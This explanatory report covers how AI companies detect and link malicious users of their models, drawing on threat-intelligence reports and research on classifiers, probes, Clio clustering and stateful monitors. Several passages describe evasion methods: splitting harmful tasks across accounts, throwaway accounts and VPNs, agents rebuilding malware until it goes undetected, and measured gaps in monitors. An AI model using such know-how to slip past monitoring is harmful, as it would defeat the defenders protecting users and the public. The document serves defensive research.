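# How AI Developers Detect Malicious Users by Their Behavior

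## What AI developers can observe and why behavior matters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer access to large language models, programs that write text and code on request. Some of their users are threat actors, people or groups who deliberately use computer systems to do harm, including government spies, extortionists, scammers and propagandists. Each company has a threat-intelligence team that studies threat actors. Part of the team's job is to find them among the company's own users and cut off their access. Investigators rarely learn much from a single prompt or account, so they work mostly from behavior, meaning what someone does over many sessions, with which tools and for what purpose.

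OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking threat actor who was building Windows malware and hiding it in a fake copy of a popular aiming aid for video games. The actor signed up to ChatGPT with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. Banning any one of these accounts would not have hindered the actor. OpenAI linked the accounts under the name "ScopeCreep", banned them, and worked with the code host to take down the malicious repository. It credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how that works, and outsiders can't tell whether other accounts escaped. The actor's routine had a clear weakness, though, because each new account had to continue work on the same unfinished program.

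Other operators return after being banned. OpenAI believes the people behind "High Five", a campaign of bulk political comments in the Philippines, tried several times to return after losing their first accounts. STORM-2035, an influence operation with likely links to Iran, returned after OpenAI first disrupted it in August 2024.

Single requests are an equally poor guide to intent. In an October 2025 update to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls into a gray zone, where translating a text, modifying code or building a website could be innocent or malicious. One Russian-speaking malware developer, refused after asking openly for malicious code, requested individually harmless building blocks instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. Across conversations, however, the developer kept returning with slightly improved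 versions of the same code, which looked like steady development rather than curiosity. OpenAI therefore says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

### What a provider can see

Conversations are the richest record. Users paste in whatever they need help with, which can reveal what they are doing. When the ScopeCreep malware crashed, its developer gave ChatGPT the error report and the code, which let OpenAI see the live servers that controlled infected machines. Members of "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese influence operation, had ChatGPT draft a performance review of their campaign, including timelines and account maintenance tasks. OpenAI found that the network's social media posts closely matched the review.

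Tool calls let developers observe what a model does as well as what it and the user write. A model working as an agent can ask the software around it to run a command or open a file, and the provider's servers handle each request. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, labeled GTG-10007, that used agents built on Anthropic's model Claude to look for flaws in network and security appliances. The agents made thousands of calls, often in immediate succession, to a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. A legitimate security researcher might make a similar series of calls, but the group was also trying to break into government appliances, and the combination is much harder to explain as legitimate research.

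Investigators can see when an account is active without collecting extra data. The accounts in "VAGue Focus", another operation that OpenAI reported in June 2025, were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. In a Korean-language cluster that OpenAI banned later that year, many accounts were active in narrow time windows, and each was used for one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions or configuring servers.

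Developers can also see the details that users provide when they sign up or connect. An email address can link an account to abuse elsewhere. In at least one case, the address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or access. Developers can use a network address to estimate where a user is, or sometimes to tell that the user is hiding their location. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts whose operators connected through VPNs, services that replace a user's network address with their own. The operators still wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. Paid accounts also leave billing details, and a program that connects with an API key, a secret string, runs up charges for the key's owner. If the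 key is stolen, this trail misleads investigators because the activity appears to come from the owner.

### What stays out of sight

A provider can no longer follow a user's work once it leaves the provider's own model. Chinese-language operators who used ChatGPT for phishing also asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they eventually used. Sometimes a competitor supplies the missing information. OpenAI was able to link an influence operation exposed by Anthropic in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, under the name "A2Z", only because Anthropic had published the details. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI warned that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model.

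Developers cannot observe how people use models that run locally. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, where no company logs the prompts. Some of the China-linked hackers whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT for help doing this. In June 2026, OpenAI noted that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasizes locally deployed Chinese models. OpenAI could not say why the operators of the two banned clusters had chosen an American model.

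AI developers also usually have little view of the victim's network, although they can see more when attackers use agents. In most of its 2025 cases, OpenAI saw malware being built but had to look elsewhere for signs of its use, for instance on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files. Some of the attacks in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran partly through the model. A Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, had Claude run commands on victims' systems, harvest credentials and move from machine to machine, so Anthropic had a record of those steps. An implant that reports directly to the attacker's own server leaves no record with the AI provider. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw a different part of the same actor's methods. In July 2026 it published an analysis of how malware and data theft spread through compromised hotel WiFi, while Anthropic could see the AI-driven workflows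 behind the campaign.

### The Pyramid of Pain

A provider holds many clues, some much more valuable than others. Security teams had a way to rank such clues long before language models arrived. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco, orders an attacker's traces by how much trouble the attacker suffers when defenders detect and block each kind. Indicators cause that trouble only if defenders respond to them quickly, a condition that people often forget.

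The levels, from the bottom up, are those that Bianco (2014), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, went through in a set of conference slides.

- **Hash values.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A match is almost certain proof that two files are identical, which makes hashes the most trustworthy indicators of all. They are also about the least useful, because any change to the file, even an accidental one, produces a different hash.
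- **IP addresses.** VPNs and other relays make a new network address trivial to get. An attacker who has written the address into the malware's settings has slightly more to do.
- **Domain names.** These take registration and usually a fee, but some providers let customers automate the switch.
- **Network and host artifacts.** It is hard to do anything useful on a computer without leaving traces, such as an odd file name, a peculiar pattern in web requests or a typing error in the text with which a program identifies itself. The attacker has to find the telltale trace before removing it.
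- **Tools.** Bianco told of a team that met the same tool again and again for more than a year. The attackers could easily swap the part that handled network traffic, but a distinctive signal came from deeper inside, and once the defenders had learned to detect it the tool was finished. A replacement takes time to test and to learn.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).** These are the attacker's goals, the methods used to reach them and the way the attacker carries them out. In Bianco's example the tactic is to pack stolen data into encrypted archives before moving it out, the technique includes cutting the archives into files of exactly 650,000 bytes, and the procedure is the precise commands. Public catalogs now number many such techniques.

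The order depends on how hard each indicator is for the attacker to replace and has little to do with confidence. Everything below the top is something the attacker owns or leaves behind. TTPs, in Bianco's words, "are the expression of the attacker's training", and retraining people repeatedly may become so expensive that the attacker gives up on the target. In practice, an attacker can discard an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace such as a hash or a domain, but has to unlearn a TTP. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) starts from the same premise, that detection at higher levels puts a greater burden on the adversary, and presents a method from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense based on it.

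### An equivalent for AI accounts

Bianco designed his pyramid for intruders in corporate networks, but a company that runs a model sees different traces. The ranking below adapts the pyramid to AI accounts. It was made for this report, not taken from Bianco or any developer, and its middle levels are debatable.

| What the provider recognizes | Bianco's counterpart | What the operator must do to replace it |
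|---|---|---|
| Email address and account | Hash value | Sign up again, as the ScopeCreep actor did for every conversation |
| Network address | IP address | Connect through another VPN or relay |
| Phone number, payment card or API key | Domain name | Buy, borrow or steal a new one |
| Habits of use, such as prompt language and working hours | Network and host artifacts | Notice the habit and get the whole team to drop it |
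| Code, prompt templates and scaffolding | Tools | Rebuild and test them |
| Working method: goals, order of tasks, division of labor | TTPs | Redesign the operation and retrain its people |

Scaffolding here means the code, tools and stored memory around a model that let it carry out many steps by itself.

STORM-2035 fits the ranking fairly well. When the operators returned, they tried harder to keep their workstreams separate, and the new accounts' public comments appeared only on X, while the earlier accounts' content had also appeared on Instagram and websites. OpenAI still recognized them. But reports can include only the returning operators that developers recognize, so this case can't show how often changing methods helps operators avoid detection.

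GTG-20006 fits Bianco's model less well. His upper levels are hard for attackers to change because people have to write tools and learn to use them, but this actor had handed much of that work to AI agents. The agents checked whether security products detected the actor's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". If that holds widely, blocking a tool will hurt attackers far less than it did in 2014. The top level may also become easier to change, because the human operators stepped in mainly to edit the instruction files that drove the agents' workflows, and editing a file is much easier than retraining a team. Anthropic was still better placed than an antivirus maker, because the cycle of detection and repair ran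 through Claude, and Anthropic could therefore observe the routine that made the malware easy to replace.

Attackers who misuse AI models can also switch to another model, an option that Bianco's pyramid doesn't include. An intruder who wants a particular company's secrets has to get into that company's network, but someone who wants help with code can use another provider or a local model. So whatever a developer detects, the attacker can't lose much more than they would by switching. That loss depends on how much better the guarded model is for the job, so it varies between attackers and changes over time.

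### The teams and their reports

OpenAI's investigators belong to a team called Intelligence & Investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team works with its wider Safeguards staff. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Microsoft Threat Intelligence also study attacks beyond their companies' own AI products.

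Anthropic gives the most explicit description of its routine, in *Threat Intelligence*. The team detects suspicious activity with its own tools and with leads from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the actor did and how, and attribute the activity to somebody "where the evidence allows". They ban the accounts and use their findings to strengthen policies, product safeguards and classifiers, which are models that score text or sessions for signs of prohibited use. The company also shares the findings with governments, partners and the public. A developer can ban accounts without identifying who is behind them, as OpenAI did with the Korean-language accounts mentioned above, which it could not attribute independently.

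Public reporting began in February 2024, and by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. The cases are a selection. Anthropic calls its own the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. The main reports are these:

- **February 2024:** OpenAI publishes its first report, on state-affiliated actors, and Microsoft publishes *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*.
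- **August and October 2024:** OpenAI reports on STORM-2035, then on a wider set of influence and cyber operations.
- **2025:** OpenAI reports in February, June and October, Anthropic in March, August and November. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* appears in the first half of the year.
- **25 February 2026:** OpenAI publishes a further set of case studies, including one on a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.
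- **10 June 2026:** OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers the two clusters that came in through VPNs.
- **July 2026:** Microsoft publishes its analysis of the hotel WiFi campaign, which it calls CaptiveCrunch.
- **25 August 2026:** OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) deals with a self-described expert community based in Israel, which accounts in Russia were promoting.
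- **September 2026:** Anthropic reports on eight months of cases, from espionage and fraud to biological misuse.
- **8 October 2026:** OpenAI reports on Russian and Iranian false fronts. The Russian one was its first case at the second-highest level of a scale for the impact of influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.
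- **16 November 2026:** Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the move from basic prompting to frameworks of several autonomous agents.

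## Finding suspicious conduct among millions of users

No company has enough staff to read everything users write to a popular model, so developers look for threat actors in stages. Automated checks that need little computing power cover every exchange. Checks that need more examine the exchanges these flag, or search large samples of traffic for patterns, and a small number of people read the conversations that remain. Some leads come from outside the company and skip the automated stages. Developers and academic researchers have tested several of these stages separately, mostly on data in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic.

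### Why a single prompt is weak evidence

Innocent and malicious requests are especially hard to tell apart in computer security, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both scan networks, look for flaws in software and test whether passwords are easy to guess. Users can explain why they are asking, but a malicious user can easily lie. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who used the coding agent Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations. The extortionist's standing instruction file for the agent presented the work as authorized security testing under support contracts. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, could truthfully write the same thing.

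Some harmful schemes involve hardly any suspicious prompts. The same report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies so they could earn money for the regime despite sanctions. Building web interfaces made up 61% of their activity, and other programming and scripting made up another 26%. The work was fraudulent because of who was doing it, which nobody could tell from the code.

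In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, as the developer who asked ChatGPT for harmless building blocks did. The attacker can also spread the requests across separate accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks with security exercises and tested a conventional monitor, which sees one conversation at a time. The monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within a single conversation, but about a fifth of those spread over several accounts.

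### Classifiers on single exchanges

When a classifier's score for a prompt or an answer passes a threshold, the provider can block the exchange or record it as a lead. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from a written set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with chemical weapons.

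Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared the flags of Anthropic's classifiers with another model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations on sensitive themes. Because the ratings also came from a model, these figures measure how much two automated systems agree, and either could be wrong in a particular case.

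A low error rate per exchange can also mean a high one per user, because a user may have many exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the traffic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless exchanges at random, a legitimate user with a thousand exchanges would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. In practice, the errors cluster on certain kinds of work, so a few users get repeated false flags and most get none. In either case, a single flag on a busy account is very weak evidence of misuse.

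### Probes on activations

A probe works from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the provider's computing costs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe scores the activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), then combines those scores into one.

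The simplest probe averaged over the whole prompt and missed 99% of attacks that the researchers had placed among long stretches of harmless code, because the code outweighed the few suspicious words. The design they selected for further tests takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, and it missed 3%. They compared this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

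| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless longer security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

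The probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues accepted this imbalance when they chose the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. That is reasonable for a product that millions of people use for other things, but it means that defenders get most of the false alarms.

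The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model costs for the same job. The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that draw on this work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also found that a probe worked best alongside another classifier. A simple probe on Claude Sonnet 4 combined with one small classifier resisted attacks better than a more expensive set of separate classifiers, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

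### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and threat actors run 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones would flag 900 malicious accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones. Although its error rates seem excellent, only about 8% of the accounts it flags would be malicious.

In general, let *p* be the share of accounts that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is then

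*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. For half the flags in the example to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

Adding a second test is an easier way to improve the result. Suppose it also catches 90% of malicious accounts but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, ten times the first test's rate. If developers apply it only to accounts that the first test flagged, it keeps 810 of the 900 threat actors and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate users, so about 89% of the remaining accounts are malicious. However, the two tests together miss 190 of the original 1,000 threat actors, up from 100 with the first test alone.

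This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a legitimate user who trips the first is no more likely than any other legitimate user to trip the second, and that the same holds among threat actors. Two tests based on the same text will rarely meet that condition. If a penetration tester's prompts trip the first classifier because they resemble an attack, they will probably trip the second too. If the second test wrongly flags 30% of the users whom the first flagged by mistake, about 3,000 legitimate accounts remain and the malicious share falls to 21%. If it repeats all of the first test's false alarms, the malicious share does not improve. When the tests tend to catch the same threat actors, fewer of the 900 drop out at the second stage, but the 100 whom the first test missed remain undetected. A second stage therefore helps most when it uses different evidence, such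 as what an account did over several weeks.

### Summaries of sessions

A provider can collect such evidence by having a model summarize what users did. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitors the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer, launched in October 2024. One model call summarizes each session, and another then summarizes those summaries. A reviewer can read an account of a user's conduct over time instead of thousands of clicks and commands, and can see, for example, that a series of harmless-looking form submissions was part of a bulk fraud. Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research.

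Summaries can also correct false alarms. A classifier that Anthropic deployed to detect conversations about nuclear weapons flagged some discussions of current events. Anthropic used hierarchical summarization to review several flagged conversations together, and this correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test attacks, including prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members probe the company's defenses and didn't know the classifier was running.

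A summary is limited by what the model includes in it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a model can also invent details, misread slang or miss what a user only implies. Summaries that cover only flagged conversations, as in the nuclear case, can't reveal misuse that the classifier missed.

### Grouping usage without a target

All the stages so far require someone to specify in advance what misuse looks like. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, lets analysts search without knowing that. A model describes each conversation in a large sample, for instance by naming the task the user wanted done. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then groups nearby embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering method. A model gives each group a title and summary, and Clio sorts the groups into a hierarchy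 that analysts can explore on a map.

Clio normally hides small groups and removes private details. Anthropic switches off some of those protections for safety investigations, so that a few authorized staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. In one such group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. In another group, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Clio also exposed accounts reselling access to Claude.

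Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so developers can afford to repeat searches. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured only how well Clio sorts topics, and the share of real abuse it finds could be far lower.

Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations. This makes it good at catching bulk operations, whose profits depend on repetition, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. A careful spy with three accounts would probably go unnoticed in a large group of ordinary programming questions. The analysis also excludes customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

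### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Clio examines past conversations in batches. A stateful monitor makes similar comparisons as requests arrive, so it may interrupt an attack before it finishes. In Brown and colleagues' design, an ordinary monitor first scores each new request for suspicion. The system then turns the conversation into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest group of earlier conversations, regardless of account. If the request is suspicious by itself, or if its group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and judges whether they form one attack.

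The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, at two different ratios.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Conventional | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Conventional | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

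Memory clearly helps, since the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. It added hardly any delay for about 99% of requests, because few requests reached the language model. The false-positive rates are still much too high for a monitor that refuses requests on its own. A rate of 1.47% would mean that a provider with a million harmless conversations a day wrongly interrupts 14,700 of them. Real attacks are also much rarer than one in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The monitor looks more useful as a first filter that feeds slower stages.

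Six testers with full knowledge of the system spent two months trying to defeat it. They found ways to scatter related work across several groups, which delayed the review, and the researchers changed the design in response. Unexpectedly, memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, because the testers kept reusing variants of their own attacks even after switching accounts. This is some of the best experimental support for detection by behavior, since switching accounts did not hide the testers' methods. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete parts of a task.

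*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider can't trust account names or network addresses, so its system uses only the text of each request. The system has two encoders, small models that produce embeddings. One is trained to place fragments of the same harmful plan close together even when they share no vocabulary. The other recognizes near-copies of earlier requests so that the system can reuse its earlier decisions. TwinGate detected about 77% of split-up harmful plans while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, and on average it intervened at the second or third fragment. It runs on one server with four graphics processors. The same three models split up the tasks for both training and testing, so TwinGate may perform worse against a person who divides the work differently.

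Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that each new fragment is harder for the attacker to find, because it has to look different from all the earlier ones and still serve the plan. If every earlier fragment rules out a share *γ* of the usable wordings, finding the *i*-th fragment takes at least on the order of 1/(1 − *γ*)^(*i* − 1) attempts. With a hypothetical *γ* of 0.3, the tenth fragment takes about 25 attempts and the twentieth nearly 900. This growth is exponential, but a program can easily make 25 attempts, and an attacker can keep the number of fragments down by doing some of the work on another model. The formula also assumes that the wordings ruled out by different fragments hardly overlap. In simulations with attackers who adapted to the defense, 18% of attacks still succeeded. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), tested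 a stateful monitor on questions about biology and cybersecurity and found that decomposition attacks could often get past it.

Monitors also struggle to raise alarms at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. It gave credit only when the first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and forwards the stolen passwords at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be a guess, and one at message 71 would be too late. Every configuration timed its alarms poorly on split-up tasks, even though the best were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors that judged the agent's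 actions scored 0.95 on split-up tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions to the agent. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection. However, the benchmark allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, and a 10% rate would flag almost a million legitimate accounts in the hypothetical example above.

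### Tips from outside

Investigators can use outside information to find activity that no classifier would flag. Anthropic found many of the North Korean job-fraud accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges with partners. It also pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

A good tip makes detection more accurate by narrowing the search to a group in which malicious accounts are more common than one in 10,000. Suppose half the accounts in the group are malicious. The hypothetical detector that was right about 8% of the accounts it flagged would now be right about 99.9% of them. But tips cover only what somebody else has already noticed, often after the harm is done, and a mistaken tip can direct suspicion at innocent people. Once investigators have confirmed one malicious account, they can look for others run by the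 same operator.

### Human review

People review whatever remains after these stages. At Anthropic, designated staff read flagged conversations in a secure environment, and the company does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone. Reviewers can consider information that a score leaves out. In the role-play case, reviewers removed the accounts because of the coordination between them, since Anthropic doesn't generally ban a user for one sexually explicit conversation.

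Reviewers also have to decide which cases deserve a long investigation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of attack techniques an account had used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). GTG-1002, an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, reached the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. Lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to others on the victim's network, was a better sign of danger. The 54 actors who had used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap probably exists because Anthropic's scoring gives such activities a high weight.

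Developers then use confirmed cases to improve the earlier stages. After GTG-2002, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of operation. After the study of banned accounts, it extended its classifiers and probes to cover the conduct of high-scoring actors. It also began sending riskier dual-use requests through a verification program for defenders.

This feedback makes a known method harder to reuse, but it also makes the statistics harder to interpret. The share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The figures may also omit operators whose methods resemble none of the earlier cases.

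## Linking separate accounts to one operator

Once investigators have confirmed that an account is malicious, they look for others that the same people run. They group the accounts or events that they judge to have one operator into an activity cluster, which they can usually do without knowing who the operator is. Banning a single account delays the operator by only a few minutes, but banning the whole cluster can stop the work, provided the investigators have found most of it and haven't included unrelated people who resemble the operator.

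### What linked accounts share

The simplest way to link accounts is to compare how they register, pay and connect. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a business behind fraudulent dating apps used many throwaway accounts but sent its requests through a US proxy, a server that passes on other computers' traffic. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies that copy American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. The agencies also advised providers to compare timing across accounts and to flag new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately rather than gradually.

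An operator can change all of these traces without changing the work, and the agencies found that some of the companies had automated the removal of metadata from their traffic. Two accounts that pay with the same card very probably belong to the same operator, but a card can be easy to replace, like the hashes at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid.

Working hours are somewhat harder to disguise. In 2022 Meta reported that a Chinese influence operation typically posted during the Chinese working day, when most Americans are asleep. In 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the same operation, which it called "Uncle Spam", and found that their users had asked ChatGPT for the best times to post. OpenAI thinks they may have been adapting to being exposed. Software can publish posts at any hour, but someone still has to be awake to write the prompts unless that is automated too.

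Programs that send thousands of requests usually fill in a fixed prompt template, and its exact wording can link the accounts that use it. An operator can quickly reword the template but can't easily do without one, because a program that processes the answers automatically needs them in a predictable form.

Targets are among the hardest things for an operator to change, since they are often the reason for the operation. The "Sneer Review" network attacked a Taiwanese video and board game, smeared a Pakistani activist who had criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan, and commented on the closure of the US aid agency USAID. Hardly anybody writes about all three subjects. Targets can also link a model's user to an attack carried out elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an actor it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards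 the actor sent phishing messages to all of those accounts.

Analysts can link separate pieces of work through their code, even without account names. Google's analysts examined many samples of HONESTCUE, a malicious program that uses Gemini to write part of its code. Each sample differed slightly from the last, and a single submitter had uploaded them to VirusTotal, perhaps to see whether antivirus products would catch them. The analysts concluded that one person or a small group was probably developing the program, though they couldn't connect it to any activity they already knew about.

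### ScopeCreep

The developer of the ScopeCreep malware tried to prevent this kind of linking by opening a new ChatGPT account for every conversation, so no account contained more than a fragment of the project.

Many of the fragments were ordinary programming problems. In one conversation, the developer couldn't get a web request to work in the programming language Go. Others dealt with certificate errors on a server, moving that server to more robust software, and sending messages to a Telegram channel. Some were more suspicious, such as a request for commands to make Windows's built-in antivirus ignore certain files.

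However, the fragments fit together. The finished malware stole passwords and login cookies from the victim's browser and alerted the developer on Telegram to each new victim. It also sent encrypted web traffic through port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic, and the developer had asked ChatGPT about certificates for exactly that setup. A programmer might have an innocent reason for any one of these choices, but two unrelated programmers are unlikely to both make all of them.

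The shared program was probably the best link between the accounts, though OpenAI doesn't disclose which traces it used. To remove that link, the developer would have had to rewrite the code before every request or do more of the work without ChatGPT, and either would have used up much of the time the model saved.

OpenAI appears to have caught the project early. Some samples had reached VirusTotal, but the company saw no sign of wide distribution. It doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how long it took to find them. The case is good evidence that investigators can connect accounts with almost no history, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

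### Weighing links as odds

Statisticians face the same problem when they decide whether an entry in a hospital register and one in a census describe the same person. Their method, record linkage, starts with the odds that two records match before anyone has compared them. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

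Each ratio compares two probabilities:

LR = P(the accounts share the trace, given one operator) / P(the accounts share the trace, given different operators)

Suppose that half of all pairs of accounts with the same operator share a certain prompt template, while only one in 20,000 unrelated pairs does. A pair with the same operator is then 10,000 times as likely to share the template as an unrelated pair (0.5 divided by 0.00005). Shared traces that are rarer among unrelated accounts are stronger evidence of a common operator.

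The starting odds that two accounts share an operator are usually very low. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and the operator of one known malicious account runs ten others. If investigators pick another account at random, the odds that it belongs to the same operator are about 1 to 1,000,000. Now suppose this account shares three traces with the known one: the address of a relay server (with a ratio of 50), a rare prompt template (10,000) and an unusual list of targets (1,000). All these numbers are hypothetical. The last column of the table shows the result if investigators discover that the template is a public download. Unrelated users would then have it in common a thousand times as often as a rare one, which lowers its ratio to 10.

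| Evidence so far | Odds if the template is private | Odds if the template is public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Relay address | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 20,000 |
| Relay address and template | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2,000 |
| Relay address, template and target list | 500 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Odds of 500 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.8%, and odds of 1 to 2 to a probability of 33%. If the investigators banned every account with all three traces in the second case, they would ban two unrelated accounts for each one that belonged to the operator. The accounts are the same in both columns, and the odds differ only because the investigators have learned where the template came from.

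Differences between accounts are evidence against a shared operator, so investigators who list only the matches will be too confident that the accounts are linked. If accounts with one operator use the same prompt language 90% of the time and unrelated accounts do so 50% of the time, a difference in language has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. That difference would reduce odds of 500 to 1 in favor of a shared operator to 100 to 1.

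Developers also have to choose the right group of unrelated users for comparison. A template for testing web servers may be rare among all users of a model but common among people who test web servers for a living. The innocent accounts most likely to resemble an attacker's belong to these professionals, so a ratio estimated from all users will exaggerate the evidence against them.

### Evidence that arrives in a package

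Multiplying the ratios, like combining two classifiers, is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The formula for a second trace, B, should really assume the first, A:

LR of B given A = P(B shared, given A shared and one operator) / P(B shared, given A shared and different operators)

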